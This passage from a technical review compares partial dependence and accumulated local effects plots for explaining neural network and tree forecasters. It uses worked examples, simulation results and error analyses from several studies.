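Rudin's claim about accuracy is therefore a reasonable first guess for many forecasting problems, but it is wrong for some. Agarwal and colleagues' additive network matched an unrestricted one in predicting deaths in intensive care, but its error on Californian house prices was 14 percent higher. Those prices depend on location, which latitude and longitude determine only together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes the general point that additive networks, like older additive models, cannot represent higher-order interactions between inputs.

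Designers can put some interactions back, but readers then have more to inspect. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) gives each input several subnetworks and lets the other inputs influence how much each subnetwork counts, with a setting that controls how far the model departs from additivity. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* counts the extra plots for 24 data sets. Its model needs about eight curves beyond the usual one per input, while rival models that add pairs of inputs need between 14 and 98 surfaces on average. However, Di Cecco warns that forcing a model to stay additive may make its curves jagged as they absorb the effects of the missing interactions, and jagged curves are hard to read even if they are exact.

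### Forecasters already in use

Many people who need an explanation did not choose the model. A regulator may have to examine a bank's existing network, and a grid operator may buy forecasts from a company that does not disclose its weights. They could train an additive model on the same data and read it directly, but it would not explain the model in use. ALE requires only realistic inputs and the ability to run the existing model on them.

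Rudin recognises part of this problem, that companies profit from keeping models secret, and sees policy as the only way around it. The objection is weaker when the owner is free to rebuild the model, though switching to an additive design still means discarding a trained network. Rudin also accepts black boxes as a baseline for judging how accurate a readable model could be. An analyst who trains a black box for that purpose can use its interaction strength to decide whether an additive replacement is likely to be good enough.

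### Exact curves with more than one solution

Correlated inputs cause trouble for additive networks too. Suppose two neighbouring temperature readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in the data. The models $10x_1$, $10x_2$ and $30x_1 - 20x_2$ then make identical forecasts. Each model's curves describe it exactly, but raising $x_2$ alone has no effect in the first model and lowers the forecast in the last.

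*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) describes the general condition, concurvity, in which some functions of the inputs, not all zero, add up to zero across the data. A model can include any multiple of that combination without changing its predictions on that data. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that near-concurvity is enough to cause confusion. They simulated an outcome that depends directly on three inputs, then replaced one of these with a related input that had no direct effect. The additive network's error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, about as much as it varied between training runs, but the new model attributed the effect to the wrong input.

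Brusaferri and colleagues warn that such redundancy is normal in forecasting. For instance, prices in the early morning hours move together. When they trained their additive network five times, it learned similar curves each time. That is reassuring about the training procedure, but other curves might still forecast equally well. Like Zhang and colleagues, they recommend examining several good models instead of relying on one.

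ALE does not solve this problem. For the three temperature models, it would return slopes of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 30 and −20, with each pair correct for its own model. An unrestricted network can divide an effect between neighbouring lags just as arbitrarily, and its ALE curves will reproduce that division.

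## Whether correlated inputs make partial dependence misleading in practice

When inputs are correlated, a PD plot misleads if the model's predictions for unrealistic input combinations are bad enough to distort the average. A good score on the data does not rule this out, because two networks can make identical forecasts on all the available data and still differ for combinations that never occur. But a PD plot recovers an additive model correctly at any level of correlation, so *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* goes too far when it rules out PD plots for all highly correlated inputs on the grounds that the method assumes independence.

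### A term that is zero on all the data

Suppose two inputs are always equal and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is $x_1 + x_2^2$. Suppose also that training produced this model:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2^2 + 3(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

The last term is zero for every observation, so no test of accuracy on such data can detect it, including cross-validation. It does affect the PD curve, which pairs each value of $x_1$ with every recorded $x_2$:

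$$PD_1(x_1) = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{3} + 3\left(x_1^2 - x_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 3x_1^2 - 2x_1 + \tfrac{4}{3}$$

After centring, the partial dependence curve is $3x_1^2 - 2x_1$, which falls from 0 to −1/3 as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1/3, then rises to 1 at $x_1 = 1$. This would mislead a reader into thinking that raising a low $x_1$ lowers the forecast. The slope of the prediction with respect to $x_1$ is $1 + 6(x_1 - x_2)$, which equals 1 for every observation in the data. The ALE curve averages only those slopes, so it is $x_1 - 1/2$, the same as without the extra term.

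The falling stretch comes from points like $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$, where the model predicts 4, twice its highest prediction for any real observation. The coefficient of 3 is also arbitrary, because the model fits the data just as well with −3. The centred PD curve then becomes $4x_1 - 3x_1^2 - 1$, which rises until $x_1 = 2/3$ and then falls.

Gkolemis and colleagues used the same pair of identical inputs with a different model to show how PD and M plots can mislead. In both cases the PD curve correctly averages the model's predictions, and it misleads only readers who take it to show how the model responds to realistic inputs.

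The example also favours ALE, because both the value and the slope of the squared term are zero on the data. A term of $3(x_1 - x_2)$ would also be zero for every observation, but it would make both the ALE and PD curves for $x_1$ four times as steep. The same ambiguity affects neighbouring temperature readings in additive networks.

### Apley and Zhu's simulations

Nobody would add such a term on purpose, but training might produce something like it. Apley and Zhu tested this with the 200 points scattered around the diagonal of a square. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each input, which makes the correlation between the inputs about 0.97, and set the outcome to $x_1 + x_2^2$. Because this formula is additive, PD and ALE would both be right if a model learned it everywhere.

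The first model was a regression tree fitted to outcomes without noise. Cross-validation selected a large tree with 100 leaves, about two observations per leaf. Its ALE curves were close to the correct line and parabola. Its PD curve for $x_1$ was much too high at low values, because the average there includes the empty corner where $x_1$ is small and $x_2$ is large, and the tree overestimated the outcome in that corner. The PD curve for $x_2$ was too low at low values because the tree underestimated the outcome in the opposite corner.

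A tree's prediction in a corner with no data depends on which splits extend there. At $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 0.9$, the formula gives 1.01. A tree that divides this region only by $x_2$ groups the corner with the data near (0.9, 0.9) and predicts about 1.71, while one that divides it only by $x_1$ groups the corner with the data near (0.2, 0.2) and predicts about 0.24. The observations lie along the diagonal, so they give little reason to prefer either tree.

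For the second experiment, Apley and Zhu added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the outcome and fitted a neural network with ten hidden nodes. They repeated this 50 times, each time with 200 new observations. The cross-validated $r^2$ was between 0.965 and 0.975, compared with about 0.972 for a perfect model, so the networks appeared to be about as accurate as possible. The ALE curves were close to the true effects in every repetition, but many of the PD curves were too far off to be of much use.

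This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce large errors away from the data without any loss of measured accuracy. It doesn't show how common the problem is, since both experiments used the same two inputs, small sample size and very high correlation. The comparison of the 50 networks is also visual, with no error figures. Heiß and colleagues have since broken down the errors of both methods into bias and variance.

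PD seems less likely to mislead when the network is trained on more data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Interpretation*, trained networks with one hidden layer on 100,000 simulated observations, 500 times as many as Apley and Zhu used. In one case the outcome was $x_1^2 + x_2$ plus noise, and the correlations among the three available inputs were between 0.96 and 0.99 in absolute value. The PD and ALE curves still matched closely.

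Even this sample size did not remove the problem. In a harder case with five inputs, the network's $R^2$ was 0.988, just short of the theoretical 0.989. Yet two of its PD curves that should have been flat were not, including one for an input that does not appear in the formula for the outcome.

### The bicycle network

Apley and Zhu also compared the ALE and PD curves of their network for hourly bicycle rentals, using the feeling temperature, which takes humidity and wind into account. The ALE curve rises until about 26 °C and then falls, while the PD curve keeps rising, even beyond 40 °C. Apley and Zhu blame extrapolation for the difference and prefer the ALE curve because it agrees much better with common sense.

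The two curves clearly differ in a way that would matter to a user, but the example may not show which one is right. Nobody knows the true effect of feeling temperature in these data, so there is nothing to compare the curves with. *Comparison of ALE and PDP*, a chapter in the LMU Munich textbook, avoids this difficulty by using a prediction function written by hand. It explains that with a fitted random forest, one could never be sure whether a plot was wrong.

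Common sense about cyclists is a poor substitute for a known answer, because the plot describes the network's predictions, which may be wrong. If the network wrongly predicted more rentals in extreme heat, an accurate plot would show that. Apley and Zhu recommend effect plots partly because a counterintuitive curve can expose an unreliable model, and an analyst who chooses whichever plot looks sensible loses that check.

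We also probably can't use common sense to judge this curve. Actual temperature, humidity and wind speed are separate inputs to the network, so both plots show how the forecast changes when the hour feels hotter but those three stay the same, which hardly ever happens outdoors. People do avoid cycling on very hot days, but on those days the actual temperature is high too. The network could forecast well even if its output fell with actual temperature and rose with feeling temperature. Apley and Zhu show no curve for actual temperature, so readers can't check whether this is the case.

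Interactions could also explain part of the gap. Very hot hours are mostly summer afternoons, and the ALE curve at 35 °C describes the network's response at those times. The PD curve at 35 °C also averages over winter nights. If heat affects the predictions differently by hour or month, the curves would differ even for a network that was correct everywhere.

The two curves support more modest conclusions about the network, and these are compatible. The ALE curve shows that in hot hours, a slightly higher feeling temperature lowers the predicted rentals on average. The partial dependence curve shows that setting the feeling temperature to 40 °C in all 17,393 hours gives a higher average prediction than setting it to 26 °C. Even the ALE result is coarse at the top of the range, because with 100 quantile bins, the hottest one percent of hours, about 174, share a single bin.

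### Two inputs with opposite effects

A more recent simulation, in which the true effects are known, shows a different kind of failure. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2025) simulated 3,000 patients followed for up to five years. Two highly correlated measurements had equally strong but opposite effects on risk, so a higher $x_1$ improved survival and a higher $x_2$ worsened it. The researchers fitted a random survival forest, a set of decision trees that together predict the probability of surviving beyond each point in time.

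In the PD plots, the average predicted survival probability changed by less than 0.2 for each input, so neither seemed to matter much. The ALE plots showed a strong positive effect of $x_1$ and a strong negative effect of $x_2$, as in the simulation. Langbein and colleagues explain that the PD average relies on many pairs of values that do not occur in the data.

A simpler version shows why the PD curves were flat instead of wild. Let the outcome be $x_1 - x_2$, with both inputs between 0 and 1 and never more than 0.05 apart. Every outcome then lies between −0.05 and 0.05. A forest that predicts averages of its training outcomes can't go outside that interval, even for $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, where the formula gives 1. Its PD curve for $x_1$ can therefore rise by at most 0.1, although the true effect over the whole range is 1. The ALE curve can rise by close to 1 because it adds up small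 increases in the forest's predictions for different observations along the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$.

So the ALE curve recovers the formula behind the data much better than the PD curve does. But no single prediction by this forest could change by anything close to 1, and the PD curve correctly shows that setting $x_1$ to a high value for everyone would barely change the forest's average prediction. The PD plot would mislead a doctor about what affects survival, while a user who read the ALE curve's total rise as the possible change in one patient's forecast would overestimate that change.

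### When the curves agree

PD and ALE curves have the same shape when the inputs are independent or the model is additive, so the gap between them should usually be small when correlation or interactions are weak. When correlation is strong but the relationship is nearly additive, the curves still agree if the network extends that relationship correctly beyond the data, as it did in Liu and colleagues' additive case.

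PD and ALE plots can differ even when the network extrapolates well. In another simulation by Liu and colleagues, the outcome was $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ plus noise, and the correlation between the inputs was −0.985. Apart from constants, the exact PD curve for $x_1$ is $x_1$ and the exact ALE curve is about $x_1 - 0.49x_1^2$. The network's estimated PD curve should have been straight and bent only slightly, so most of the gap between the plots came from a real difference in what they measure rather than from error.

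On ordinary data sets, the choice between partial dependence (PD) and accumulated local effects (ALE) curves often makes little difference. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested how well each kind of curve reproduces a model's predictions. For each held-out observation, they added the heights of all the centred curves at the observed input values to the average prediction, then compared the sum with the model's own prediction. Across 13 real data sets and four kinds of model, PD curves reproduced 70.2 percent of the variance in the predictions and ALE curves 71.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

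That near-tie is a problem for the blanket rule, because the test uses only realistic observations, where ALE should have the advantage. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that ALE gains from avoiding extrapolation and loses about as much when inputs interact, but they did not test this. An average over 13 data sets can also hide large differences in a few of them, and none of the models received the long runs of neighbouring lags typical of forecasting.

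Their simulations are closer to that situation. Each used 2,000 observations of eight inputs, with the same correlation between every pair. Selbæk and Hammer checked how much the PD score improved when they multiplied each curve by a constant chosen to fit the predictions. If the inputs are independent, this should bring almost nothing, so a large improvement suggests that the curves have the wrong size:

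| Correlation between inputs | Neural network | Gradient-boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3% to 0.3% | −0.1% to 0.3% | −4.1% to −1.5% |
| 0.30 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.60 | 18.0% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| 0.85 | 59.0% | 7.1% | 3.9% |

At a correlation of 0.85, the original PD curves reproduced only 54 percent of the variance in the network's predictions, compared with 89 percent for the boosted trees and 91 percent for the forest. Rescaling raised the network's figure to about 81 percent, so its curves had roughly useful shapes but misleading heights. A PD plot of a network may therefore be acceptable at a correlation of 0.3 and seriously wrong at 0.85.

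Selbæk and Hammer think the trees did better because their predictions stay within the range of values learned from the data, while a network's predictions can keep rising or falling beyond it. They did not test this explanation either. Even if it is correct, trees would not be safe in general, since the same limit on predictions probably flattened the PD curves in the survival simulation. That simulation compared the curves with the formula that generated the data, whereas Selbæk and Hammer compared them with the model's predictions.

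### What a gap between the curves means

ALE and PD curves are both cheap to compute for a single input, so an analyst can draw them together. Liu and colleagues recommend adding the M plot, centring all three curves and looking at which of them coincide:

| Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All three coincide | The input has little correlation with the others |
| PD and ALE coincide, M differs | The input is correlated with others, but its contribution is mostly additive and extrapolation has done little harm |
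| PD and ALE differ | The input interacts with correlated inputs, or extrapolation has distorted the PD curve, or both |

As a qualification to the top row, the curves also coincide when the correlated inputs have no effect on the predictions, because the M plot then picks up nothing from them. Two curves can also agree and both be wrong. If two correlated inputs have opposite effects, as in the survival simulation, the M plot can be nearly flat because the effects cancel, and the PD plot can be nearly flat because of extrapolation. Only the ALE curve would then show the effect.

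Liu and colleagues suggest using individual (ICE) curves to separate the two explanations in the bottom row, although they note that these curves do not show how severe the extrapolation is. The curves are useful here because dots mark the actual observations. In the example with the extra term $3(x_1 - x_2)^2$, the curve for an observation with $x_2 = 0.9$ falls until $x_1 = 0.73$ and then rises, and its dot is at $x_1 = 0.9$. Every other curve also rises at its dot and falls only at values of $x_1$ more than 1/6 below it. The falling part of the PD curve therefore comes entirely from combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ that do not occur.

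The same check would help with the bicycle network. An analyst could draw separate curves for hot and cold hours. If the predictions fall with feeling temperature for hot hours but keep rising up to 40 °C for cold hours, the PD curve's rise comes from cold hours paired with impossible feeling temperatures. That rise would still matter to anyone who planned to use the network under unusual conditions.

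Retraining the network several times gives another check. If equally accurate networks have similar ALE curves but very different PD curves, as in Apley and Zhu's 50 repetitions, the data largely fail to determine the predictions averaged in the PD curves. Stable PD curves are less informative, because networks of the same design may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

With very strong correlation, it may be impossible to tell an interaction from an extrapolation error using the data alone. For example, if two inputs are again always equal and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the models $x_1x_2$ and $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$ make the same predictions on all the data. They also have the same ALE curve for $x_1$, which is $x_1^2/2$ plus a constant, but the PD curve is a straight line for the product and a parabola for the sum. The models differ by $(x_1 - x_2)^2/2$, which, like the term in the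 earlier example, is zero on all the data. The straight PD line of a network that has learned the product is correct if the inputs really interact and an artefact if they don't. Deciding which requires observations in which the inputs differ, or knowledge of the subject from outside the data.

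## How accurate an estimated ALE curve is

Comparing PD and ALE plots also requires accurate estimates of both curves. An estimated ALE curve varies somewhat with the sample and the choice of bins.

### Choosing the number of bins

Wide bins hide detail in the curve. If one bin runs from 6 am to 10 am, the plot joins its two ends with a straight line, and a rush-hour peak at 8 am disappears. Wide bins also move observations further from their recorded values, which brings back the extrapolation that ALE is meant to limit. Narrow bins reduce both problems but leave fewer observations in each average, so the averages are noisier.

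Chang and Chang (2025), in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, measured this trade-off with a known formula in place of a trained model, so that all the error came from estimating the curve. They adapted the test from Gkolemis and colleagues, who designed it for DALE, the version of ALE that takes the model's slope at each observation and moves nothing. The first two inputs are strongly correlated, and the formula changes violently where they differ by more than 1.2. A third, independent input makes the slope for $x_1$ vary between observations with a standard deviation of 20. The true curve for $x_1$ rises by about 40 over its range. With 1,000 observations, the root mean squared errors were:

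| Number of bins | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 79.97 | 37.96 | 10.03 | 4.64 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| DALE | 3.15 | 1.81 | 1.62 | 3.09 | 4.76 | 5.01 |

DALE doesn't move observations, so the gap between the rows shows how much error moving them adds to ALE. With five bins, ALE's error is six times DALE's. With 40 bins, the moves are short and the two errors are similar, but both are three times DALE's lowest error because each average uses only a few very noisy slopes. This formula is an extreme case, designed so that extrapolation causes large errors.

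Errors also accumulate. Each bin's average contains some random error, and the running sum carries that error to every later height. Suppose bin $k$ has width $w_k$ and contains $n_k$ observations, whose slopes have a standard deviation of $s_k$. For a smooth model, the variance of the uncentred curve at the right edge of bin $m$ is then approximately

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{w_k^2\, s_k^2}{n_k}$$

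If an input runs from 0 to 1 and has 1,000 observations, the bins can be compared by assuming that the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.5 in every bin. With 10 equal bins of 100 observations each, each step of the curve has a standard error of 0.1 × 0.5 / √100 = 0.005, which accumulates to 0.016 after ten steps. With 100 bins of 10 observations each, each step has a standard error of 0.01 × 0.5 / √10 = 0.0016, which again accumulates to 0.016 after a hundred steps. The extra bins make the curve more jagged, since the standard error of the slope in a single bin rises from 0.05 to 0.16, but they don't make the curve's height less accurate.

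A smooth neural network tolerates narrow bins better than a set of decision trees does, because the trees' predictions jump. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulated case, moving $X_3$ across zero changes the outcome by $10X_2$, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 5.8. The ALE curve estimates the average jump using only the observations in the bin that contains zero. With 1,000 observations and 20 bins, that bin holds 50 observations and the estimate has a standard error of 0.82. With 100 bins, it holds 10 and the standard error is 1.83. Any error in the estimate shifts the whole curve to the right of zero up or down relative to the part on the left. A PD curve uses all 1,000 observations, so its standard error is only 0.18.

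The number of bins varies in practice. Apley and Zhu write that it should usually be much larger than 5, and their package guide suggests about 100. Chang and Chang use 40 by default, and *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which introduces a rule-based prediction method, uses 20. RHALE chooses the bins automatically. A simple precaution is to draw the curve with several numbers of bins and distrust any bump that appears with only one of them.

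### Four sources of error

Heiß and colleagues published the most complete analysis of these errors in March 2026. They compare an estimated curve with a true curve, which is what the same method would draw, given unlimited data, for the function that generated the outcomes. PD and ALE therefore each have their own true curve. The expected squared error at any point on the curve is

$$(\text{model bias} + \text{estimation bias})^2 + \text{model variance} + \text{estimation variance}$$

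| Part | Where it comes from | PD | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model bias | Models trained on different samples share the same mistake | Average error of the predictions, including those for unrealistic inputs | Average error of the small changes in prediction |
| Estimation bias | The averaging systematically misses the fitted model's own curve | None on holdout data | Blur within bins, and bins with no observations |
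| Model variance | Another training sample would give a different model | Depends on how much predictions vary between models | Depends on how much the small changes vary between models |
| Estimation variance | Another sample of observations would give different averages | Shrinks as $1/n$ | Scales with $K/n$ |

For a given model, the estimation variances are

$$PD:\ \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat f(x_j, X_{\setminus j})\big] \qquad\qquad ALE:\ \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{\sigma_k^2}{n(k)} \approx \frac{K}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \sigma_k^2$$

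where $\hat f$ is the fitted model and $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the prediction differences in bin $k$. ALE has a further term for the chance allocation of observations to bins. The factor $K/n$ appears because each ALE average uses only about $n/K$ observations, whereas each PD average uses all $n$. It doesn't follow that doubling the number of bins always doubles the variance. In a smooth model the differences shrink as the bins narrow, and the two effects cancel, as in the example with 10 and 100 bins. At a jump they do not.

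Heiß and colleagues checked these rates without fitting a model, using samples of 10 to a million observations from a smooth function. For an input with interactions, PD's error fell roughly as $1/n$. ALE's error was closer to $K/n$ in small samples and approached $1/n$ in large ones. For an input without interactions, the centred PD curve had almost no error at any sample size, while ALE's error dropped sharply once there were as many observations as bins. One observation per bin is enough here because all the differences within a bin are equal.

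Which of the four parts count as errors depends on what the reader wants to learn. A regulator who wants to know how a bank's existing network behaves needs the curve of that network, including the network's mistakes, so only estimation bias and estimation variance can mislead them. For someone who wants to learn about the process behind the data, all four parts are errors.

### What the simulations found

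Heiß and colleagues used three settings, each with two extra inputs that have no effect:

| Setting | True function | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$ | Normal, with a correlation of 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
| Friedman's test function | $10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3 - 0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5$ | Independent, uniform |
| Wave interference | Amplitude of the sum of two waves with amplitudes $x_1$ and $x_2$ and phases $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ | Independent |

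They added noise with a standard deviation one fifth of the outcome's and drew samples of 1,250 or 10,000 observations. They fitted boosted decision trees and a generalised additive model (a sum of smooth curves that here also included surfaces for pairs of inputs) to each sample, once with well-tuned settings and once with settings chosen to overfit. They repeated every combination 30 times and computed all curves at 100 points. They did not test a neural network.

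There were three ways to choose the data. The first used all observations both to train the model and to compute the curve. The second trained on 80 percent and computed the curve on the remaining 20 percent. The third, five-fold cross-validation, trained five models, computed each one's curve on the fifth of the data that it had not seen, and averaged the five curves. For $x_1$ in the correlated setting, with tuned boosted trees and 1,250 observations, the mean squared errors were:

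| Data used for the curve | PD | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.2807 | 0.0162 |
| Validation data | 0.3008 | 0.0471 |
| Cross-validation | 0.2950 | 0.0315 |

On training data, PD's error was 17 times ALE's. The two methods estimate different curves, but the comparison is reasonably fair because the true curves vary by similar amounts, with a variance of 1 for PD and about 1.4 for ALE. Almost all of PD's error was bias, which on validation data was 0.54 and accounted for 96 percent of the squared error. The trees made the same mistakes about unrealistic input combinations in sample after sample.

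Increasing the sample to 10,000 observations reduced the validation error by 89 percent for ALE, to 0.0054, but by only 40 percent for PD, to 0.1802. Extra observations reduce noise and fill the bins, but they add few examples of a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$.

This result partly reversed for the additive model with pairwise surfaces, which could represent the true function closely. With 1,250 observations, PD's error was 0.0051 on training data and 0.0089 on validation data, while ALE's was 0.0022 and 0.0148. PD's main disadvantage disappears when the model extrapolates correctly, so ALE, which needs more data, is less accurate on the smaller validation set.

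ALE was less accurate than PD when the inputs were independent, a case where the two true curves have the same shape and PD does not extrapolate. For $x_1$ in Friedman's function, the tuned trees' validation error was 0.0416 for PD and 0.1411 for ALE. Most of ALE's variance came from estimation (about 0.074 of 0.094), while PD's estimation variance was about 0.004. The difference was far larger for overfitted trees, whose ALE curve had a variance of 1.02 on training data and 4.66 on validation data, compared with 0.09 and 0.11 for PD. A variance of 4.66 means a typical error of 2.2 on a curve with a range of about 7. Overfitted trees contain many spurious jumps, and ALE's narrow bins leave few observations to average them out.

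These results are a reason not to choose ALE automatically. It greatly reduces error from extrapolation but is noisier, so it can be the less accurate method when correlation is weak or the sample is small. A network's smoothness should reduce the noise from jumps, but this experiment cannot show by how much.

### Training data or holdout data

Analysts disagree about whether to compute the curve on training data or on holdout data, which the model did not see in training. In simulations by Heiß and colleagues, using training data added no noticeable bias, even for overfitted models. For tuned trees in the correlated setting with 10,000 observations, PD's bias was 0.414 on training data and 0.420 on validation data. Holdout data seem safer because an overfitted model may behave unusually at its training points. Heiß and colleagues can also rule out one source of bias in theory only for holdout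 data.

The number of observations mattered more. With 100 bins, the 250 validation observations (a fifth of 1,250) leave about 2.5 per bin, compared with 12.5 for the full sample. This explains why ALE's error in the correlated setting almost tripled when the researchers moved from training to validation data, while PD's rose by only 7 percent. They conclude that training data are safe and often preferable, and that cross-validation is a good alternative, especially when a model may be overfitting.

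Cross-validation reduces variance partly by averaging over five models. The averaged curve helps in studying the data, but it doesn't describe any one of the five models or a separate network that a company uses. To explain an existing network, it is better to run that network on as many realistic observations as possible.

The simulations drew every observation independently, but in forecasting data, neighbouring hours of temperature or demand resemble each other, so a year of hourly data contains less information than 8,760 independent rows. The most recent year, which forecasters usually hold out, may also differ from the training years, so a difference between a training curve and a holdout curve may reflect changed conditions instead of overfitting. Heiß and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

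### Using the network's slopes

DALE leaves observations where they are and also saves time. Training software can compute a network's slopes with respect to all its inputs in a single pass, and Gkolemis and colleagues reuse those slopes for every curve and every number of bins.

The time DALE saves over ALE grows with the number of inputs. On the hourly bicycle data, with a network of six hidden layers and 711,681 parameters, one curve took 0.85 seconds with ALE and 1.17 with DALE. Curves for all 11 inputs took 10.9 seconds with ALE and 1.39 with DALE. For a network with 100 inputs and 100,000 observations, ALE took 15 minutes and DALE a few seconds. This difference could matter to a forecaster who wants to examine hundreds of lags.

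The two methods gave almost identical curves for the bicycle network with 200 bins. With fewer bins they differed mainly for the hour of the day. Taking the curve with 200 bins as correct, the squared error, as a share of the curve's variance, was:

| Number of bins | 100 | 50 | 25 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| DALE | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The hour takes only 24 values, so most of the 200 bins behind the reference curve are empty, and the curve depends on the network's slopes at whole hours. The slope at exactly 8 am may differ from the change in the forecast between 8 and 9. The ALE errors that Gkolemis and colleagues attribute to extrapolation may partly come from this difference. For an input like this, placing bin edges on whole hours would let ALE compare forecasts at two values the network was trained on, which arguably describes the network's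 behaviour better than either row of the table.

A drawback of DALE is that its heights at the bin edges are not exact for an input without interactions, whereas ALE's are. Suppose a network has learned $x + 0.01\sin(200x)$, a straight line with a ripple too small to see. Its slope swings between −1 and 3. In a bin of width 0.1 with 10 randomly placed observations, DALE's estimate of the rise has a standard error of about 0.045, even though the ripple can change the true rise by at most 0.02. ALE is therefore the better choice when bins are narrow and the network's slopes are erratic, and DALE is better when wide bins would require ALE to move observations far.

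### Testing a small box around each observation

Chang and Chang's method, A2D2E, keeps ALE's bins and running sum but estimates the slope at each observation differently. It draws a small box around the observation and computes the model's prediction at every corner. The estimated slope for an input is the average prediction on the upper face of the box minus the average on the lower face, divided by the length of an edge. Under a simple model of the errors, these corners are the D-optimal choice, meaning they make the joint uncertainty of the estimated slopes as small as possible. Unlike DALE, A2D2E works on models without usable derivatives. Chang and Chang prove that its estimate approaches the true ALE curve as the data grow and the bins and boxes shrink, provided the fitted model approaches the true function quickly enough.

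Their main tests use nearest-neighbour models, which predict by averaging the outcomes of the most similar training observations. In the setting with the highest correlation, A2D2E had a smaller error than ALE for all six additive functions, by between 5 and 27 percent. For $x_1 + x_2^2$ with an irrelevant third input, the errors were:

| Dependence between inputs | PD | ALE | DALE | A2D2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
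| None | 0.031 | 0.109 | 0.195 | 0.089 |
| Low | 0.093 | 0.112 | 0.201 | 0.083 |
| High | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.199 | 0.091 |

PD beat ordinary ALE in every row, which also suggests that noise can outweigh extrapolation in samples as small as these, with 300 observations each. The DALE column has little bearing on neural networks because a nearest-neighbour prediction is often constant until the set of neighbours changes, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. A flat curve for every input would score about 0.196, very close to DALE's results.

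A2D2E improved less on ALE in other tests. On three functions with interactions, the two methods' errors differed by less than 5 percent at high correlation. In the test with the violent formula, where slopes exist, A2D2E's error was within 0.02 of DALE's for every number of bins. Chang and Chang concede that the improvement is modest when the model is not sensitive to unrealistic inputs, and that ALE is then an alternative that takes less computation.

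A2D2E requires too many predictions to be practical for many forecasting models. A box in $p$ dimensions has $2^p$ corners, so a model with 24 hourly lags would require 16.8 million predictions for each observation. Adding inputs also moves the corners further from the observation. If each edge is one bin wide, a corner of the 24-dimensional box lies about 2.4 bin widths from the observation, while ALE moves the observation by at most one bin width. A2D2E suits models with few inputs and no usable slopes, whereas neural network forecasters usually have many inputs and usable slopes.

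### What an uncertainty band leaves out

The simplest band around an ALE curve comes from the standard errors of the bin averages. Gkolemis and colleagues give a formula for DALE, and the Python package PyALE uses the t-distribution. Okoli (2023) argues in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* that there is no justification for assuming ALE values follow a t-distribution. This objection matters most when bins contain few observations, because averages of many observations are usually close to normally distributed.

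Okoli prefers the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws rows at random with replacement and recomputes the curve from each sample. Bins based on each sample's quantiles would differ, so the software sets the bins once from the full data and reuses them. Another package, ALEPython, draws only 10 percent of the rows by default. Curves from samples that small vary about three times as much as curves from full-size samples, so ALEPython's bands are not comparable with ordinary bootstrap bands.

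All these bands are computed for a fixed model, so they show only estimation variance. To include model variance, the analyst has to retrain the model on each new sample. Okoli recommends this for small data sets and counts most with fewer than 2,000 rows as small. Of the nine ALE packages in Okoli's survey, five drew no intervals, and only Okoli's own could retrain the model. Retraining a large network hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, but even five or ten runs give some idea of the variation.

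*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) compares both kinds of band for a curve that relates students' predicted mathematics grades to their Portuguese grades. The curve is a conditional version of the PD plot, not an ALE curve. Most of the uncertainty came from the model, so a band for estimation error alone would have been far too narrow. The paper also warns that resampling may understate the variance. Drawing single hours at random from a time series is a further reason to expect this, because it treats neighbouring hours as independent. Drawing whole weeks keeps most of the dependence.

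Neither kind of band accounts for bias. In the correlated simulation by Heiß and colleagues, the standard deviation of the tuned trees' PD curve between samples was 0.11, but the curve was typically off by 0.54. A band of two standard deviations would have been narrow and stable but would mostly have missed the true curve. For ALE, the corresponding figures on validation data were 0.16 and 0.15, so a similar band would usually have covered the true curve. This check isn't possible on real data, because measuring bias requires knowing the true function.

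RHALE's band shows how much local effects differ between observations. It does not narrow to zero as the sample grows, so readers should not treat it as a confidence interval.

### How far a curve can change

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, derive limits on how much a curve can change when the data or the model changes. If a model $f$ becomes $f'$ and the data stay the same, then

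$$|PD - PD'| \le \max|f - f'|, \qquad |ALE - ALE'| \le (x - x_{\min})\,\max\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial f'}{\partial x}\right|$$

The PD limit depends on the largest difference between the predictions anywhere, including at unrealistic inputs. The ALE limit depends on the largest difference between the slopes within the input domain, and it grows along the curve because slope errors accumulate.

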